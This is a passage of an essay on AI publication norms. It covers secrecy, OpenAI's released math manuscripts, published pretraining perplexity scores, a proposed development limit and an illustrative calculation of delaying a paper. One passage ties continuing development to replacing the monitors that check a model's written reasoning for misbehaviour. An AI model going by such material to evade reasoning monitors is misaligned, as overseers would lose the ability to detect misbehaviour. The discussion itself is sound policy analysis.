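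Secrecy probably explains only part of this gap. Universities don't need a company's permission to publish, but their share was almost as low. Their problem is more often a lack of data, because only the companies can see how customers use a model and what goes wrong. We also can't tell from the study whether a company kept research private or never did it, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other terms.

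Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to records from deployed models. Verified academics would get limited samples, and accredited auditors would see more under nondisclosure agreements. Researchers could then study the harm a model causes without learning how to build it. The companies would need to guard the records, though, because a rival could train its own model on the answers in them.

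Secrecy about methods can also hinder safety work. Some critics of the GPT-4 report said that withholding so much made it harder for outsiders to develop safeguards. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that DeepMind's restrictions would slow innovation. Slower innovation would hurt careful companies, but people worried about careless ones see slower progress by competitors as part of the benefit.

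### Mathematical proofs from an unreleased model

A laboratory can publish what a model produces while keeping the model and its training method private. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI also published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families.

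Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about its author. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI had also translated about 42% of the main results into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof is logically sound. People still have to judge whether the results are new or important.

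OpenAI's claims about the model are much harder to check. An independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI said each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, but it withheld the prompts and the figures for individual problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, who thinks the claim that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt should be considered unverified until others can repeat it with the model.

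A less cautious developer gains little from this release. It could train a model on the proofs, but 722 manuscripts are few compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1. It also learns that a model can do this kind of mathematics, which may persuade it to spend more on developing the same ability. The public gets almost all of the mathematics and mainly loses the ability to judge how capable the model is.

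### Publishing a measure of progress

OpenAI's other disclosure that autumn showed how its models had improved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that labs usually treat such figures as trade secrets.

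The score is log-perplexity, the average error for each token that a model predicts. Lower is better, and one can convert it into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token:

*typical probability = e^(−log-perplexity)*

OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own private code. The probabilities below follow from its scores.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI says the model could do |
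|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in writing |
| Unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Produce major mathematical results |
| Possible future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on this score and other measurements, and to stop there until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible condition for continuing is having a replacement for the systems that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the essay, dated 22 November, announced no agreement and that 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not the proposed limit.

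Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent. The essay doesn't explain how OpenAI achieved the scores, but they might encourage a rival to spend more on an approach that is working, in this case pretraining, as the graphs for o1 might have.

The score also misses what a model gains from later training, such as the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, though it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A developer could therefore keep making its model more powerful while staying within a limit based only on pretraining.

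Companies' scores are also difficult to compare, because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could compare the score of 0.819 it reported for its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI had let it use the same test data and both companies divide text the same way. Giving every developer that data would make comparisons easier, but a dishonest developer could train on it and get a misleadingly good score.

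Anthropic had not published equivalent figures when thezvi wrote. He urged the company to do so, but thought restrictions following its public share sale might prevent publication until mid-December.

A limit would also stop the leading laboratories first. Less cautious developers could continue until they reached the same score, so the leaders would lose their advantage during the pause. If those developers then ignored the limit, they could overtake the companies that had kept to it. The figures help the public most if somebody can measure the models of all serious developers and hold those developers to the agreement.

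OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its AI agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The company thinks laboratories should have to report signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Laboratories could use such reports to warn governments without disclosing the methods that produced the improvement.

### Estimating the effect of one paper

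A laboratory deciding whether to publish a method has no comparable measurements to rely on, but it can make its guesses explicit. Suppose it has found a cheaper way to train models to use software tools. For each group of developers, it estimates how many could use the paper, how many months each would gain, and how likely each is to skip safety evaluation:

*untested months = developers × months gained × chance of skipping evaluation*

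All the numbers here are invented. They assume that the laboratory publishes the paper and code immediately.

| Group | Developers able to use it | Months gained by each | Chance of skipping evaluation | Untested months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivals | 5 | 4 | 10% | 2 |
| Mid-sized developers | 10 | 18 | 40% | 72 |
| Small groups | 20 | 8 | 50% | 80 |
| Total | 35 | | | 154 |

A six-month delay cuts each developer's gain by six months, or to zero if the gain was less than that. The strong rivals then gain nothing, the mid-sized developers gain 12 months each, and the small groups gain two months each. The total falls to 68 untested months.

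Suppose instead that the paper comes out without its code, and that the strong rivals need two extra months to write their own, the mid-sized developers need three, and the small groups can't do it at all. The total is then 61. Delaying the paper as well would reduce it to 36.

These results depend heavily on the guesses. The next table changes only the chance that a mid-sized developer skips safety evaluation:

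| Chance for mid-sized developers | Publish everything now | Delay six months | Leave out the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 32 | 16 |
| 40% | 154 | 68 | 61 |
| 70% | 208 | 104 | 106 |

Judging by the untested months that remain, leaving out the code looks twice as effective as a delay at 10%, but the delay is slightly better at 70%. Nobody knows the true percentage for real developers.

The benefit of waiting also depends on what other laboratories publish. With the original numbers, a six-month delay prevents 86 untested months, but only 29 if someone else publishes the same method and code after two months.

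In this example, the delay also slows developers that test their models, which lose 114 months of progress compared with 86 for developers that don't. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the method is, which the calculation leaves out.

The laboratory could instead publish a cheap safety test with the paper, so that fewer developers skip evaluation. If this halved the chance of skipping in every group, the total would fall from 154 to 77 without any delay. That is probably optimistic, since a developer that doesn't care about testing may ignore even a free test.

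### Reviewing papers before publication

Partnership on AI, an organisation that works with companies and researchers on responsible AI, has published a white paper with six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The recommendations are meant to preserve the benefits of publishing research while reducing the harm. The organisation thinks researchers should publish most work as openly as possible.

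For riskier work, its draft guidance suggests that researchers could wait until safeguards are ready, release the work in stages, or wait for an event such as another group preparing to publish something similar. They could also announce a release date, or a date on which they will reconsider. A fixed release date is probably the hardest to misuse for commercial purposes, because everyone can see whether the company keeps to it. A company that promises to publish when safeguards are ready can keep finding reasons to wait.

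Partnership on AI also discusses reviews inside laboratories, where a quick first check could let low-risk papers through and leave more time for the others. Researchers are rarely trained to assess social risks, so a pool of outside experts could advise them under nondisclosure agreements. But researchers might be tempted to avoid a slow review, and small organisations may be unable to afford one. Partnership on AI also warns that a company could use responsible publication as an excuse to protect its intellectual property.

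NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to consider the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. This may make researchers think about misuse, but they can consider a risk and still publish without delay. DeepMind's approval process can delay a paper, though the reported reasons for it were mainly competitive.

No one seems to have published a test of whether reviewing AI papers in this way reduces harm. A laboratory could start by having two panels assess the same papers separately. If the panels often disagreed about which papers were dangerous, the laboratory would have little reason to trust either panel's decision to delay one. If they agreed, it could record their predictions and check a few years later who had used the published methods, and for what.
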